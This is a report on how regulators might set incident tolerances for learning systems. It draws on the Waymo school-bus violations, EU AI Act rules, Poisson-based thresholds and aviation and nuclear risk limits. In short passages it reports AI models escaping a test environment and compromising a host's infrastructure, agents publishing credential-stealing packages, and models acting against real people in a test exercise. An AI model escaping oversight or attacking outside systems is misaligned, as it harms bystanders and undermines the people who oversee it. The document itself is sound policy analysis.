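Another violation two days later involved a bus on a route for children with special needs. By the time the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, the district had documented 23 violations, according to Education Week (2026).

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with a *recall query*, which examines whether a recall has solved the problem it was meant to solve. The query, RQ26006, covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of those Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's filing, which refers to "a large number of reported incidents" (the total is not public)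 and places most of them after 17 November 2025.

### Did the fix reduce the violations?

The fix did not end the violations, but it may have made them rarer. We can't tell from NHTSA's statement that the majority of incidents came after the fix, because far more time passed after it than before. If there had been 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 24 in the next eight months of school, most would have come after the fix, yet the monthly rate would have fallen by 70%.

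Fourteen of the violations in the Austin school district happened before November, over about ten school weeks, or about 1.4 a week. From 1 December to 23 January there were four in about five school weeks. The earlier rate would have produced about seven. If the fix had changed nothing, there would still have been about a 17% chance of four or fewer, so the drop is encouraging but could easily be luck. The comparison also assumes that Waymo's cars met school buses about equally often in both periods.

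The rule of three suggests how long to wait before saying that a fix works. If the old rate would have produced three incidents by now and there have been none, the rate has probably fallen. In Austin, that would have taken a little over two school weeks without a violation. Waymo expressed confidence in its fix on 5 December, less than three weeks after the rollout ended and with Thanksgiving in between, and there had already been another violation on 1 December. The company also had evidence from validating the new software before installing it, but the results on Austin's streets did not yet support its claim.

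Violations per encounter are a better measure than incidents per week. If Waymo counted every stopped school bus its cars met and how often they wrongly passed one, it could compare the releases directly. If the cars wrongly pass one stopped bus in 100, Waymo needs 300 encounters without a violation after a fix to show that the rate has fallen at all, which a large fleet could collect quickly.

Waymo's main reply to the recall query is that it has had no school-bus citations since March. Something has probably changed, because at the previous autumn's pace there would have been only about a 0.1% chance of going four school weeks without a citation, and the company has gone much longer than that, even excluding the summer holidays. The change may be in the cars, though it could also be in how often the police issue citations for violations. The reply is compatible with NHTSA's statement if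 most of the later incidents happened between November and March.

Waymo's record on injury crashes provides almost no evidence about whether its cars now obey the rule against passing stopped school buses. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) quotes Waymo as "incredibly proud" of its safety record, and the cars may well crash less often than people do. But suppose that passing a stopped bus injures a child one time in 5,000. Twenty-five violations would then have about a 0.5% chance of injuring anyone, so there would probably be no injuries even if the cars were still breaking the rule.

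### One kind of violation, several possible causes

Neither agency has determined why the cars kept passing buses. The fix may not have covered every situation in which the original fault occurs. The cars may have a different fault with the same result, or the software may be working as designed while remote assistants give wrong answers. More cameras and closer attention could also have raised the number of reports without any change in the cars' behaviour.

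The case of 12 January looks different from the fault in the recall, which made cars drive on to clear the way. Here the car waited, asked for help, and moved only after a person gave it the wrong answer. If that answer was the cause, changing how cars yield to buses would not have prevented the violation. Better training for assistants might have, or a clearer picture on their screens, or a car that could recognise a bus with flashing lights without asking. The theory of mentors assumes that the adviser is almost always right, but in this case the car would have been safer without the advice.

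One case can't show how many of the later violations had the same cause. If most came from wrong answers by remote staff, the software fix may have worked and Waymo's remaining problem is its staff. If most came from the original fault, the company misjudged its own remedy. The incident count is consistent with both explanations, so until somebody sorts the incidents by cause, they show that the correction was incomplete but not which part failed.

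The faults may also have a common cause. One of the two recalls that Rivers reports from 30 November 2026 concerns cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. As with the school buses, the cars drove on when they should have kept waiting. This could be a coincidence, or Waymo may have been correcting separate examples of a more general weakness in how the cars decide when to move again.

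A developer can reduce exposure to a failure without knowing its cause. During a 2026 recall over construction zones, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy, according to NHTSA. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to pause service during school travel times. That pause would have prevented most of the later violations in the city, whether they came from the old fault, a new one or an assistant's mistake, and Waymo would have lost a few hours of service each school day.

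## What regulators now expect: no incidents, or acceptable risk

When a Waymo car drove past a stopped school bus in Austin, two legal standards applied. Texas traffic law forbids every such pass. Federal vehicle safety law requires a recall only when a defect creates an unreasonable risk. The newer rules for AI systems mostly follow the federal approach. They allow some risk but rarely specify how much.

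### Rules that allow no violations

Under the Texas Transportation Code, a driver who meets a school bus with flashing signals must stop and "may not proceed" until the bus moves off, its driver waves the car on, or the signals stop. The rule exempts drivers when the bus is on the far side of a divided road, but it makes no allowance for rare mistakes. A first offence carries a fine of $500 to $1,250, and a court can suspend the licence of anyone convicted twice within five years.

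This rule allows no violations, but a driver who commits one can pay the fine and keep driving. It also gives little guidance about a fleet. Thousands of cars running the same software have no single licence for a court to suspend, and the rule doesn't set how many fines should end the service.

In 1958, the US Congress set a stricter standard by making the absence of risk a condition of sale for food additives. Under the Delaney clause, no additive counts as safe if it is "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal", regardless of the dose. Chemists at the time could usually measure traces down to about one part per million. By the 1980s they could measure parts per billion, so the same food could fail a test it had once passed.

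The clause also made no exception for trivial risks. In the 1980s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to allow two colourings with estimated lifetime cancer risks of at most one in nine million and one in 19 billion. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled in *Public Citizen v. Young* that a matching clause for colourings forbade both.

For pesticides, the zero standard may have made food more dangerous. The National Research Council reported in *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) that the clause kept out new pesticides with tiny cancer risks, while older, more dangerous ones stayed on the market under earlier approvals. It estimated that a uniform standard of negligible risk would remove about 98% of the cancer risk from the pesticides it analysed. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause and instead required a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result".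 The clause still covers additives and colourings. In January 2025 the FDA used it to withdraw the dye Red No. 3, which causes cancer in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism does not occur in humans.

Counts of AI incidents depend on detection in the same way. Under a rule of zero detected incidents, a developer that improved its monitoring would seem to have made its system worse.

### Rules that accept some risk

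The table gives the operative words of four laws that allow some risk to remain.

| Rule | What it demands | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US vehicle safety law | Protection against "unreasonable risk of accidents" | In force |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers" | Passed, with the full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
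| UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving | No unreasonable risk, and driving at least as good as a competent human's | Adopted in June 2026 but not yet in force |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Remaining risk that "is judged to be acceptable" | Applies from December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 to products such as medical devices |

US courts have interpreted "unreasonable" case by case. In a 1975 case about wheels on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it has a "significant number of failures" in normal use. The court defined "significant" as more than trivial, and said the threshold depends on how important the part is. A failure rate tolerable for a radio could therefore justify a recall for steering.

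The British benchmark is a careful and competent driver, who is safer than the average one. Suppose a tenth of drivers cause a third of all crashes. The other nine-tenths then crash about 26% less often than the average, so a car that only matched the average would fail. Under the Act, an automated car can sometimes break traffic law and still count as driving "legally", provided it has "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". The Texas rule has no such allowance. Ministers still have to turn the Act's phrases into a working standard through a statement of safety principles.

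The UN rules use nearly the same benchmark. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* quotes the January draft, which required a system to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, records the adoption of Regulation No. 185 at a meeting on 22–26 June 2026. Countries have six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before late December. The United States does not belong to the agreement behind it, but takes part in a parallel agreement on global technical regulations.

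Neither UN text sets a maximum crash rate. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must instead present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. UN News (2026) reports that they must also have an audited safety management system and monitor and report on their vehicles' performance after release.

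In the EU, the company itself is usually the first to judge whether a risk is acceptable. *Article 9* of the AI Act, on the European Commission's website, requires companies to remove or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design, and then to control what remains. They must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but the Act doesn't specify any numbers. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the company also assesses its own compliance without an outside body.

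*Acceptable* could therefore mean very different things to different companies. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting it through an older principle in safety law, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". This principle requires a company to keep adding precautions until the next one would cost far more than the added safety is worth. At the least, a company could not skip a cheap fix on the grounds that its overall risk was already low.

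*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed these requirements in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. Cars, aircraft and now machinery come under their own product laws instead, which are to include similar requirements eventually.

### Which changes need new approval

An approval applies to the system that the regulator or company examined, but a system that keeps learning may soon behave differently. The EU normally requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives the example of a change of operating system or software architecture, and treats a system with a new purpose as a new system.

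A learning system would need constant reassessment if every change it made counted as substantial. *Article 43*, as published by the European Commission, therefore exempts changes the company has "pre-determined" at the first assessment and described in its technical documentation. A company cannot list in advance everything its system will learn, but it can specify which parts may change, what data they may learn from and which tests each new version must pass.

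Article 15(4) of the Act also requires companies to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's own outputs distort what it learns next. For example, a hospital program that chooses patients for extra tests will find more disease among them because nobody tests the others as thoroughly. It may then conclude that it should choose the same kind of patient even more often.

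The FDA has worked out this approach in more detail for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device, so the manufacturer can make the planned changes without asking again. In guidance first finalised in December 2024, the agency recommends that a plan for AI software describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks.

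Suppose a program finds nodules on lung scans, and its plan allows retraining on images from new scanners as long as each version finds at least 92% of the nodules in a fixed test set. The manufacturer can release a version that finds 93%, but not one that finds 91%. If the original clearance covered only adults, the manufacturer has to apply again to use the program on children.

| System | Changes without new approval | Changes that need approval |
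|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in the EU | Those the company specified at the first assessment | Other changes that may affect compliance, and any new purpose |
| US medical device with a change plan | Those that fit the plan and pass its tests | Those outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| Driverless car under US federal law | Software updates in general | None, but the company must recall a car with a safety defect |

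The last row reflects US vehicle law, which lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Waymo therefore needed no federal approval for the August release that caused the school-bus fault, or for the fix.

A change plan might not have caught that fault anyway, because the new prediction method was dangerous only in combination with older code and could have passed every test run on it alone. A plan protects only against planned changes that go wrong in ways its tests can detect, so monitoring after release is still necessary. The European Commission's *Recital 155* lists the risks from systems that continue to learn as one reason to require such monitoring.

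### What companies have to report

The AI Act's reporting duties mostly cover harm, not violations. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, a "serious incident" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A near miss would usually not qualify. The crash-reporting order that NHTSA issued in 2021 had a similar gap, because it did not require a report when a car passed a school bus without hitting anyone.

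Companies must report an incident involving a high-risk system within 15 days of learning of it, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page. The deadline is ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The article formally took effect in August 2026, but the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027, so it will probably have little effect before then.

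After reporting an incident, the company must investigate and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before it changes the system in any way that could hide the cause. In a system that learns, an ordinary update might erase the behaviour that investigators need to see. If the developer keeps a copy of every version, it can correct the system in use and still preserve the faulty one.

Article 55, which already applies, separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office, but the Institute for Law & AI doubts that it had to under the literal definition of a serious incident, because nobody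 was hurt and "property" seems to mean physical objects.

The European Commission's guidelines extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind companies or courts. OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded a public registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. The Institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

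California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, three of the law's four categories of incident require physical harm or, in one case, at least $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Most of the testing incidents of 2026 hurt nobody, so the law would often not cover them. California's governor has ordered officials to recommend a wider definition. The Institute proposes that developers report near misses and any autonomous cyberattack or escape from their controls, even if it does no harm.

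The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using a much older power, consumer protection law, which forbids "unfair or deceptive" practices. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the agency was investigating possible violations. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. An incident alone does not meet that test, but a company that promises safeguards it does not have could be guilty of deception even if nobody is hurt.

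### Testing on the public, and who pays for harm

Article 2(8) of the AI Act, reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, exempts most research and testing before a product goes on sale, but not tests in real-world conditions. One of the two main ways a company can run such tests is to join a regulatory sandbox, where it agrees a plan with a national authority and works under supervision. Each EU country must have access to a sandbox by 2 August 2027. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) predicts that sandboxes will help regulators write better rules, but also cites a World Bank warning that paperwork and lack of resources could outweigh the benefits.

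The second way is to test outside a sandbox under the Act's rules on real-world tests, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 60*. The company needs an approved plan, but 30 days of silence from the authority counts as approval unless national law provides otherwise. A test can last six months and be extended once for another six. Participants must normally give informed consent, and the system's decisions must be ones that can be "effectively reversed and disregarded".

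That last condition is a legal version of the assumption behind most learning theory, that a learner can recover from its mistakes. It could hardly apply to a car, since nobody can reverse a collision. The July 2026 amendments added Article 60a, which lets EU countries allow road tests and similar trials. It keeps most of Article 60's conditions, including consent, but leaves out reversibility. The consent rule protects people who take part in the test, but a pedestrian crossing the road has not consented to it.

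Companies with permission to test must still pay for the harm they cause. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, companies in a sandbox "remain liable" for damage to third parties, but they are exempt from administrative fines for breaking the Act if they follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. Companies that test under Article 60 are also liable for damage, and that article does not protect them from fines. Utah similarly suspended licensing rules but not liability for its acne pilot.

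Even so, a victim may have to prove a lot to get compensation, because both articles rely on existing liability law. A new EU product liability directive covers software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it was defective. But manufacturers have a defence if they had not yet put the product on the market or into service. If this defence covers a test system, the victim may have to show under national law that the company was at fault. Compensation for road accidents is easier to get in countries such as Germany, where a car's keeper is liable even when not at fault.

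In the United States, liability depends mainly on state law. California requires companies that test automated cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages. Criminal responsibility can fall on someone other than the company. When an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the company settled with members of her family, and a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against it. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

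### The case for expecting zero

Herzberg had not agreed to take part in a test, and many people object to accepting such a death for the sake of progress. Lack of consent is a strong reason why a test car should be no more dangerous than the traffic around it. But pedestrians have not agreed to the risk from human drivers either, and the law still allows people to drive. Lack of consent therefore does not show that a test car must be perfectly safe, unless one would apply the same rule to everyone else on the road.

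The Uber case better supports another argument, that companies could learn about many dangers elsewhere. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it did not take a fatal trial to discover that people do this. A regulator can reasonably expect no violations where a danger is already known or a simulator could have revealed it. The argument is weaker for unforeseen dangers such as the Waymo fault, although a broader test of the August release might have found that one.

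Another worry is that companies will treat any permitted number of incidents as an allowance to use up. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes a related experiment in which six Israeli day-care centres began to charge parents a small fine for collecting their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have come to see lateness as a service they could buy. Companies may respond differently from parents, and a larger fine might have worked. Still, the experiment shows that a stated price can weaken a sense of obligation, and a stated tolerance for incidents might do the same.

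A regulator can also make zero a goal without punishing every failure to reach it. In 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted *Vision Zero*, the aim that nobody should be killed or seriously injured on the roads. Annual road deaths fell by 59%, from 541 that year to 221 in 2019. Great Britain's fell by 51% over the same period, although it had no such national goal for most of that time. The goal may have helped, but the comparison suggests that most of Sweden's fall had other causes.

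### The case against

If a company can lose its permission to operate over a single incident, it has a reason to hide one. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to NHTSA. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and in 2024 the company admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. California did not have a zero-incident rule, but such a rule would presumably have given Cruise a stronger reason to hide the dragging.

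Punishing reported incidents also favours companies that don't look for them. Suppose one company causes ten violations and finds nine, while another causes thirty and finds three. On the reported figures, the second company looks three times as safe.

Aviation has the best evidence that people report more when they have less to fear. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after a misunderstanding about its approach, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 the agency asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the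 reports and remove the names.

A pilot who reports a violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident. The scheme now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. In 2001 Denmark gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment. According to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), the Danish air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Most of the increase surely came from controllers' greater willingness to report.

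These schemes mainly protect individual pilots and controllers, who share the danger and gain little from a violation. An AI company may profit from releasing a system early, so full immunity would be harder to justify. The Institute for Law & AI suggests a weaker version, in which the AI Office would treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith and focus on monitoring rather than punishing them. At present, reporting an incident can be expensive for a company. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes that authorities may order measures, including a recall, within seven days of receiving a report.

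Regulators can also give companies a reason to report incidents by punishing concealment more severely than the incident itself. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes it a crime to withhold certain safety information or give false information. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk rather than to assign blame.

Strict standards can also discourage safety improvements. The FDA observed in 2019 that the AI devices it had approved so far typically used "locked" algorithms, which do not change with use. A locked device is easier to check, but it repeats the same mistakes until somebody updates it. In the EU, high-risk systems on the market before the new requirements apply are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Their owners may therefore put off major improvements to avoid a full assessment, much as older pesticides stayed in use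 under the Delaney clause.

The biggest drawback of a zero-incident standard may be that it blocks systems that would prevent harm. Human drivers in the US cause about eleven deaths per billion miles. A fleet with half that rate would still cause five or six, and a rule that stopped it at the first death would leave the road to human drivers, who are more dangerous. In one medical test, a hypothetical adviser that recommended nothing could do severe harm in more cases than the worst AI system.

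In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND study, Kalra and Groves compared releasing automated cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of their scenarios, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. Part of the gain came from assuming that cars improve faster once they are widely used. The calculation also assumes that someone can tell when a car is 10% safer. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive at least 300 million miles without a death to show that.

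## Setting an incident tolerance for a system that learns

A regulator that accepts some incidents has to decide how many and what kind. This is hard because a dangerous system can by chance have fewer incidents in a given month than a safe one.

### What a zero-incident rule does

Suppose doctors make a harmful error in one of every 10,000 prescriptions for some drug, and a regulator tests an AI system on 50,000 prescriptions. If the errors are independent, the number of errors follows a *Poisson distribution*. When the average number is m, the chance of exactly k errors is e^(−m) × m^k / k!, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, and 0! is 1.

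A system as safe as the doctors would make 5 errors on average. Its chance of making none is e^(−5), or 0.7%, so it would fail a zero-error rule 99% of the time. A system ten times safer would average half an error and have a 61% chance of making none (e^(−0.5)), so it would still fail 39% of the time.

If the regulator allows two errors, the chance of passing is e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2). For the safer system that is 0.607 × 1.625, or 98.6%. For the system at the doctors' level it is 0.0067 × 18.5, or 12.5%.

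| Errors allowed | Chance of passing if ten times safer than doctors | If twice as safe | If only as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 91% | 29% | 4% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 54% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 76% | 27% |

The zero rule's one advantage is that a pass is stronger evidence of safety. The safer system is 90 times as likely as the human-level system to pass when no errors are allowed, but only 8 times as likely when two are allowed. A longer trial removes most of this trade-off. With 100,000 prescriptions and three errors allowed, 98% of the safer systems pass and only 1% of the human-level ones do. In a trial of that length, a human-level system would make ten errors on average, as many as the patients' doctors would have made.

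A zero-incident rule also means little until the regulator fixes the length of the trial. A human-level system has a 61% chance of a clean record over 5,000 prescriptions, but even the system ten times safer would fail 99% of the time over 500,000. If the length isn't fixed, a company has an incentive to keep its trial short.

These figures assume independent errors, but one faulty update can affect every user at once. Real counts will therefore vary more than the table indicates, and a regulator should check whether incidents share a cause before treating them as separate evidence.

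### Severity, exposure and comparison

A single tolerance for all incidents would treat a car that passes a school bus the same as a car that hits a child. NHTSA is investigating both kinds of event. Claims Journal reports that the agency opened a separate investigation in January 2026, after a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California.

The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US guidance on system safety in large aircraft, sorts failures by the severity of their worst effects and sets a separate range of acceptable probabilities for each class.

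| Class of failure | Typical effect on people | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The regulator then has to choose a unit of exposure. The International Federation of Airworthiness prefers hours to flights because time at risk relates best to people's lives. Hours work for measuring a passenger's risk, but for a specific rule the best unit is the number of chances to break it. Suppose a fleet meets one stopped school bus every 1,000 miles and wrongly passes one in 100, which makes one violation per 100,000 miles. If the company doubles its mileage by adding freeway trips, where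 no school buses stop, the rate per mile halves, but the rate per bus stays at one in 100 because the cars behave as before.

The third choice is whom to compare the system with. Average human behaviour can be a poor standard for a rule that people often break. The NTSB counted six vehicles that passed the Austin school bus on 12 January 2026, and only one of them was a Waymo car. We can't tell from one stop how often people do this, but if it were typical, a car could match human drivers and still regularly pass children getting on a bus. The careful and competent driver in British law is a better standard here. Whichever standard the regulator picks, it has to compare performance on the same kinds of road, patient or task.

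### Why a total suits learning better than a rate

A system that learns should make most of its errors early. Suppose the prescribing system starts out as safe as doctors, and its error rate halves after every 50,000 prescriptions. It would then average 5 errors in the first 50,000 prescriptions, and 2.5, 1.25 and 0.6 in the next three batches. That is about 9.4 errors over 200,000 prescriptions, compared with 20 for doctors.

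If the regulator applies the two-error rule to each period, this system has a 12.5% chance of passing the first one, so the rule would stop seven out of eight systems that were about to become much safer than doctors. If the regulator allows 14 errors over all 200,000 prescriptions, the system has about a 95% chance of passing, while a system that never improves on the doctors has about a 10% chance.

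A total also limits the harm in advance, which a rate does not. Waymo reportedly plans to quintuple its fleet to 20,000 cars, according to Claims Journal. If the permitted rate stayed the same, the larger fleet could cause five times as many incidents without breaking the rule. With a total of 14 errors, a prescribing system that made errors ten times as often as doctors would make its fifteenth after about 15,000 prescriptions, and the trial would end.

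Theory also supports setting the tolerance as a total. When only damage can reveal a danger, the system must cause at least one damaging event for each unsafe action. In the harder case that Xiong and colleagues study, the total can keep growing, but only with the square root of time. An allowance that followed this pattern might permit 10 violations in the first 10,000 uses, 20 by 40,000 uses and 100 by a million.

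A system could meet a limit on total errors while getting worse, for example by making two errors in the first half of the trial and twelve in the second. The regulator can prevent this by also applying the two-error rule to the last 50,000 prescriptions. The learning system would meet both conditions at least 92% of the time.

Requiring fewer errors in every period than in the one before would be a mistake, because small counts vary too much by chance. If a system makes twelve errors over two equal periods and its true error rate has not changed, there is a 19% chance that four or fewer fall in the second.

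The regulator doesn't know how many dangers a new system has yet to discover, so it can't work out the right total from the theory. It can start from the number of errors people would have made in the same cases and set the total lower. Once the learning period is over, the regulator has to replace the total with a permanent rate, since the system will eventually use up any fixed number of errors.

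### When a known fault comes back

When an unknown danger causes its first incident, the developer at least learns that the danger exists. The developer learns much less from later incidents of the same kind, which usually mean the fix was slow or did not work. A tolerance should therefore have a stricter limit for repeats, starting on the day the developer declares the fault fixed.

If the limit on repeats were zero, a regulator would often suspend a service even after a fix had removed most of the danger. Waymo's cars had about 14 school-bus violations in Austin in the ten school weeks before November 2025. A fix that prevented 90% of them would leave an average of 1.4 over the next ten weeks, with a 75% chance of at least one, which would be enough to trigger suspension.

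A milder response fits better. The first repeat could trigger a narrow restriction, such as no driving at school travel times, until the company has found the cause. The restriction would cause little disruption if the fix mostly works and prevent a lot of exposure to danger if it doesn't. In Austin, it would have taken effect by 1 December 2025.

The regulator also needs a definition of "the same fault". Otherwise, a company could easily argue that each repeat had a new cause and so deserved a new allowance. The violation on 12 January, for example, probably had a different cause from the recalled fault, but the danger to the children was the same. It is safer to define a repeat by what the system did, and let the company argue for an exception if it can prove the cause was unrelated.

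### Where other fields got their numbers

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, divides risks into three regions in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for most workers, and one above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them for society's benefit. It considers a yearly risk below 1 in a million "broadly acceptable".

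Between those limits, people may tolerate a risk for its benefits, but only if whoever creates it keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes the legal test from a 1949 case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner of a hazard may refuse a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

That duty partly answers the worry that companies will treat a tolerance as an allowance to use up. A company that had made 3 of its 14 permitted errors would still have to make a cheap fix.

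More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016, about one in 8,700 of the population. That is slightly above the British limit for the public, although the limit was never meant for road travel. Cars would have to become more than a hundred times safer to bring the risk below one in a million with the same amount of driving.

HSE calls its figures guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries keep risks well below them and public concern often matters more. In the late 1990s, domestic gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain, a risk within the broadly acceptable region. The regulator still took firm action because some landlords were skipping simple safety checks and endangering their tenants.

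Some limits come from political decisions about particular places. For major industrial sites, HSE treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. That figure is based on the risk from industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, which Parliament discussed and ministers judged just tolerable after improvements.

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aviation's limit of one in a billion was calculated from past accidents. About a tenth of them involved the aircraft's systems, a rate of four per 10 million flight hours. The target for all systems together was one per 10 million hours, a fourfold improvement. A large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so each was allowed a hundredth of that total, or one per billion hours.

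A regulator could divide up the tolerance for an AI system in the same way, but it would have trouble checking the result. By the rule of three, confirming a rate of one in a billion would take three billion hours of flying. Aircraft makers can calculate the rate from the parts instead. If two independent components each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. A regulator can't do this calculation for a learned policy, because the policy has no separate parts with known failure rates.

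The FAA uses the numbers to supplement engineering judgement. It also has a rule that may transfer better to AI, which is that no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. Failures with a common cause count as one, so a fault in software that runs on 3,000 cars would count as a single failure, and the rule would require some other barrier between that fault and a disaster.

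Nuclear regulators use numbers in a similar way. In Britain, they consider a member of the public's annual risk of death from any one plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) describes its accident targets in its guidance as reference levels with no legal force. The targets draw on arguments at public inquiries and on government policy.

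### Thresholds for the most capable AI models

The most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier AI, could contribute to harms that nobody can count because they have not happened yet. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish two ways to set limits in advance. A *risk threshold* is a limit on how likely a given harm may be. For example, the limit might be that a model must not raise the chance of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime by more than some number of percentage points. A *capability threshold* is a limit on what a model may be able to do before it needs extra safeguards.

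Risk thresholds address what people care about, and a company that sets one in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. But estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a company that must stay under a threshold has a reason to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds. A company would decide how much risk is too much, trace how a model could cause harm, and work out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit. It would then test for those capabilities.

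At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to say which risks they would consider intolerable, and they could define those risks by capabilities. Progress on setting numerical limits has been slow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 7% for setting a risk tolerance, because its framework described what a dangerous model could do but not how much risk the company would accept. The paper recommended stating a maximum for each type of risk, ideally as a probability and a severity. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) still find no stable scientific consensus, and they warn that new safety practices for frontier AI may undermine established risk management.

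However, some incidents with these models can already be counted. In AISI's July 2026 exercise, models acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). A tolerance for such tests could use "an unauthorised action on an outside system" as the severity class and count incidents per run with internet access. The obvious comparison is with human security testers, who would probably lose their jobs for attacking a bystander, so the tolerance should be far below the rate in that exercise.

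### How safe is safe enough?

One view is that regulators should allow a system as soon as it is slightly better than people. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) illustrates this view with two of the 500 futures that Kalra and Groves modelled. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, cars go on sale only in 2040, when they are about 90% safer, and save 580,000.

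In both futures, the cars become nearly perfect at about the same time. Most of the extra lives saved therefore seem to come from selling the cars twenty years earlier, and only some from faster learning. The difference would be much smaller if a strict standard delayed release by three years instead of twenty.

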